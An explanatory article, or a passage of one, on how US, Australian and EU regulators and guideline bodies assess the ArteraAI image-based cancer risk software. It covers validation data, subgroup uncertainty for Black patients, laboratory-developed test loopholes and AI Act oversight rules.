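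Artera's earlier models combined the slide with clinical values such as PSA. According to the FDA, the authorised software bases its score only on slide images, and any clinical data that a laboratory enters are just printed on the report. A pathologist still has some influence by choosing the slides with the highest Gleason score, but otherwise the estimate depends entirely on learned features. The case therefore shows clearly what the FDA wants to know about such features.

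Its requirements, called special controls, also apply to later devices of the same type. The company must:

- state on the label what the software needs as input, how to interpret the output, who should use it and when it may fail, and tell users to combine it with a full standard evaluation
- describe the data used to train, tune and test the algorithm, with training cases that represent the conditions of actual use
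- show that the score is precise and reproducible
- validate it on representative clinical data that played no part in development
- analyse the results in relevant subgroups of patients.

None of this requires the company to identify the features or explain an individual result. The FDA named two risks to health, a wrong or missing result and a misinterpreted result, and relied on testing and labelling to control both. The company also does not have to show that the score improves on existing risk groups or that patients do better when doctors use it.

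To test reproducibility, three laboratories each scanned slides from 52 men on five days. Innolitics, which republishes FDA device summaries, gives the full results. The estimated risk of metastasis typically varied between scans by 1% to 12.3% of the estimate, depending on the man. At worst, an estimate of 5% would typically vary by about 0.6 percentage points. All three laboratories used the same model of scanner. Artera may add other scanners without a new application if it follows a validation plan that the FDA approved in advance.

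The main clinical evidence came from 886 men at three American sites, whose slides were scored retrospectively. The table shows the estimated ten-year risk of distant metastasis, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk category | All 886 men | 72 African American men | 814 other men |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.1% (19.4–37.5) | 35.6% (1.6–77.2) | 27.4% (18.6–36.9) |
| Intermediate | 6.6% (3.6–10.8) | 8.7% (1.4–24.8) | 6.3% (3.2–10.8) |
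| Low | 3.3% (1.8–5.6) | 9.0% (1.3–26.3) | 2.9% (1.5–5.2) |

The score clearly separates men at high risk from the rest. The data also partly address Ashley Ross's objection that a low score is of little use to an untreated man because all the men in the studies had been treated. In this group, 314 men had chosen active surveillance, meaning regular checks instead of immediate treatment. Of the 234 with a low score, 3 developed metastases, and the estimated ten-year risk was 2.4%. But doctors had already judged most of these men suitable for surveillance, and some may have had treatment later.

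### What "low risk" means for a Black patient

For most men, a low result still means about a 3 in 100 chance of developing a metastasis within ten years. Of the 55 metastases in the study, 13 occurred in men in the low category, which was by far the largest.

A "low" result is much less informative for a Black man. Only 36 African American men were in the low category, and 2 of them developed metastases. Their estimated risk of 9.0% is three times the figure for other men, but the true risk could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Even if their risk were the same as that of other men in the low category, two or more of the 36 would develop metastases about one time in five. The data are therefore too limited to show whether the score underestimates risk in Black men, and a serious underestimate remains possible.

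The score also failed to separate low from intermediate risk among African American men, whose estimates were 9.0% and 8.7%. With two metastases in each category, this too could be chance. The FDA warned that the number of African American patients was limited, but still described the risk categories as "validated" in both groups. Six metastases among African American men are too few to support that description.

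Race is not an input, so a Black man and a white man with the same score receive the same estimate. A doctor could tell a Black patient that his result usually means a good outlook, but that researchers have followed too few Black men with this result to know whether his risk is the same as other men's or several times higher. This uncertainty is a reason to give more weight to his PSA, Gleason score and any scans, especially if he is thinking of postponing treatment.

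The FDA's rule requires a subgroup analysis but sets no minimum number of patients. Estimating a risk of 3% to within 2 percentage points would require following about 280 men in the low category for ten years.

### A second product on the same terms

In May 2026 the FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk of metastasis in early hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer. It used the shorter 510(k) route, which is open to devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Artera compared the breast software with its own prostate software, although the two analyse different organs and the breast software also uses the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status. Clearance did not require evidence that the two products respond to similar image features.

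The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a study of 1,271 patients, 81% of them from one site. The ten-year risk of metastasis was 16.6% in the high category and 2.8% in the low one. The risk differed by race in the high category, at 20.1% for white patients and 6.4% for African American patients. Only 63 African American patients had a high result and 4 of them developed metastases, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference is real, a high result could overstate the risk for some Black women and lead them to accept chemotherapy on that basis.

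The FDA cleared the software for prognosis only. The study could not have supported a broader clearance, because doctors had chosen the treatments. Among high-risk patients, metastases were more common in those who had chemotherapy (17.0%) than in those who had only hormone-blocking treatment (12.4%), probably because doctors had given chemotherapy to patients whose cancers looked more dangerous.

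Three laboratories also scanned 50 tumours repeatedly, using two models of scanner. Most results were stable, but one tumour near the cut-off was low-risk in every scan at one laboratory and high-risk in every scan at another, although both used the same model of scanner. For three of the 50 tumours, the usual risk category differed between the two scanner models. A patient near the cut-off could therefore receive different advice depending on where her slide is scanned.

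### How the hormone-therapy claim reaches patients

In the United States, Artera sells its ADT prediction as part of a different product with a similar name, the ArteraAI Prostate Test. HIT Consultant (2025) describes this as a laboratory-developed test, meaning one that a laboratory designs and runs itself. Artera states that the FDA authorisation applies specifically to the ArteraAI Prostate software, but a patient could easily assume that the authorisation covers everything on his report.

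American laboratories need certification under a federal programme called the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments. Artera's laboratory has this certification, according to CancerNetwork (2026). The programme checks whether a laboratory works accurately and reliably, but does not assess whether a test result should change treatment. The FDA tried to bring laboratory-developed tests under its device rules in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the change in March 2025.

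The FDA therefore examined the prognostic claim but not the predictive one, which is harder to prove. Doctors who want an outside opinion on the predictive claim have to consult guidelines.

The version of the test also matters. The model validated in 2023 used the Gleason score. Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises the government on public funding, found that a 2024 paper described a later version without it, and that the figures in Artera's American sample report matched those in the later paper. MSAC's *ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay for patients with localised prostate cancer* (2025) shows that the researchers again used RTOG 9408 for validation. Testing a new version on the same trial is useful, but a second trial is still missing.

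### Two American guidelines

The most favourable guideline comes from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, which added the test in 2024. Urology Times (2024) reported that the guideline recommended adding short-term ADT to radiotherapy for intermediate-risk men with a positive result. According to UroToday's *MMAI Model Risk Stratification for NCCN Guidelines*, a new table listed the test as both prognostic and predictive, with level 1B evidence.

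MSAC traces the "1B" grade to the scale that Simon, Paik and Hayes proposed for archived samples, on which level I requires more than one consistent study. The prognostic score has that support but the ADT prediction does not, so a single grade for both makes the prediction look better supported than it is. Targeted Oncology (2024) explained "1B" differently, as support from randomised trials with narrow confidence intervals, but the result for men who tested negative had a wide confidence interval.

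NCCN placed the recommendation itself in category 2A, which it uses when its panel agrees that something is appropriate based on lower-level evidence. This is a weaker endorsement than "1B" suggests.

The test is still in the 2026 guideline, according to UroToday's account of a talk by Jason Efstathiou. Artera says it is the only test the guideline recommends for predicting benefit from short-term ADT. NCCN's summary of selected changes in version 5.2026 covers other matters, such as abolishing the very-low-risk group, and gives no sign that the panel has revised its view of the test (NCCN, 2026). Daniel Spratt, the summary's first author, also led the 2023 study of the ADT prediction. This does not show that he influenced the entry on the test, but NCCN's endorsement is not entirely independent of the research behind it.

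According to MSAC, the guideline recommends ADT for men with unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer unless additional risk assessments suggest a less aggressive tumour. A doctor could treat Artera's report as such an assessment. But the guideline also allows doctors to use Decipher, a gene test, for the same decision, and the two tests often give conflicting results.

The American Urological Association and the American Society for Radiation Oncology are more cautious. For the 2026 amendment of their joint guideline, *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (Eastham, Auffenberg and colleagues, 2022), the panel identified eight studies of AI, but none of the amended guideline's 46 recommendations mentions an AI test. The guideline advises against routine use of gene tests on tumour tissue, though doctors may use them selectively. It calls for prospective validation before these gene tests are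 widely used to choose treatments.

The two guidelines could lead to different advice for the same man. Suppose the 71-year-old in the opening example has unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer and a negative result. Under the joint guideline, his doctor should still offer him four to six months of ADT, a strong recommendation based on the highest grade of evidence. A doctor following NCCN could reasonably suggest leaving out ADT.

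Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, had also set a price for the test. MSAC cites a 2024 fee of US$706.25, under a billing code that describes "image analysis of at least 128 histologic features". The early model calculated the same number of values for each patch of tissue, and nobody can name the features these values represent.

### What Australia asks before paying

Artera has asked the Australian government to fund the test for men with intermediate-risk cancer who plan to have radiotherapy. The company claims that the test improves patients' health, so MSAC requires evidence that it does. This could come from a direct comparison of patients treated with and without the test. Otherwise, Artera must provide evidence that the test is accurate, that its results change treatment, and that these changes improve patients' health.

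When MSAC previously considered a gene test for breast cancer, it did not accept that the test predicted treatment benefit without results from prospective studies, such as a randomised trial in which the effect of treatment differed between groups. RTOG 9408 partly fits this description because it assigned ADT at random, but researchers calculated the scores many years later. MSAC has not said whether it would accept such evidence here.

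The assessment plan also notes that Artera later used some of its validation data for training, which could inflate the model's measured performance. Only two scanner models were approved for the Australian test, and the assessors found no published validation of either. They also raised the possibility, unexplored in the American studies, that men whose tumours respond strongly to hormone loss are sensitive to it throughout the body. A positive result would then identify those who suffer the worst side effects as well as those who benefit most.

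Even the boundaries between the prognostic categories depend on an assumption about how well ADT works. Artera told MSAC that it set the threshold for "high risk" at 10% because most specialists in a survey thought ADT worth considering if it lowered the risk of metastasis by 5 percentage points. If ADT halves the risk, only men with a risk of at least 10% gain that much. But in RTOG 9408, ADT reduced the rate of metastasis by only 36%. With that effect, a man would need a risk of about 14% to gain 5 percentage points.

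Two specialist societies, one for urologists and one for radiologists and radiation oncologists, did not support public funding. Objections in the consultation included the lack of enough prospective evidence and doubtful value for money. Some urologists worried that the test might increase the use of ADT, which many Australian men with this kind of cancer do not receive. ASTuTE is unlikely to settle whether patients do better with the test, because its protocol planned to check PSA at five years in only 100 men, and MSAC's advisers saw no other planned measure of their health.

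The proposed fee is A$1,200. In the first 200 men in ASTuTE, the number planning to have ADT fell by 49, so at that price testing would cost about A$4,900 for each man who avoided the drug. Whether this is good value depends on how much harm the men avoid and how many metastases skipping ADT causes, and the number of metastases is unknown.

In July 2026, MSAC still listed the application as being at the pre-assessment stage, with no date for a decision.

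### Explanation and oversight in American and European law

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, on condition that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an image-based score needs FDA review when a company sells it as a device, however well the company can explain it. Australia makes a similar distinction. MSAC notes that PREDICT Prostate, a free online calculator, is exempt from registration because it uses only clinical data and does not analyse an image.

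This distinction is reasonable because doctors cannot check an unnamed pattern in a slide themselves. Laboratory-developed tests weaken it, because they let a company offer an unexplained prediction of treatment benefit without the review that is supposed to make up for the missing explanation.

European regulators may already be dealing with the benefit claim. The imaging company Sectra's listing, *ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay*, shows the test with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union requirements. The listed uses include predicting benefit from short-term ADT and from abiraterone, but a vendor's listing is weak evidence of exactly what the certification covers. The EU's rules for diagnostic tests require evidence that the result is linked to the patient's condition and that the test performs well in the laboratory and in patients, but they do not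 require a biological explanation.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must approve. Developers must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also disclose its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

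An unexplained score could probably meet most of these requirements, because a doctor can learn how men with each result fared and how uncertain the figures are, and can override the score. But to oversee it, the doctor would have to rely on other evidence about the patient rather than on the slide. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, that generally excludes medical devices.

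As passed, the Act would apply these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. Either way, they do not yet apply to a test in use in December 2026.
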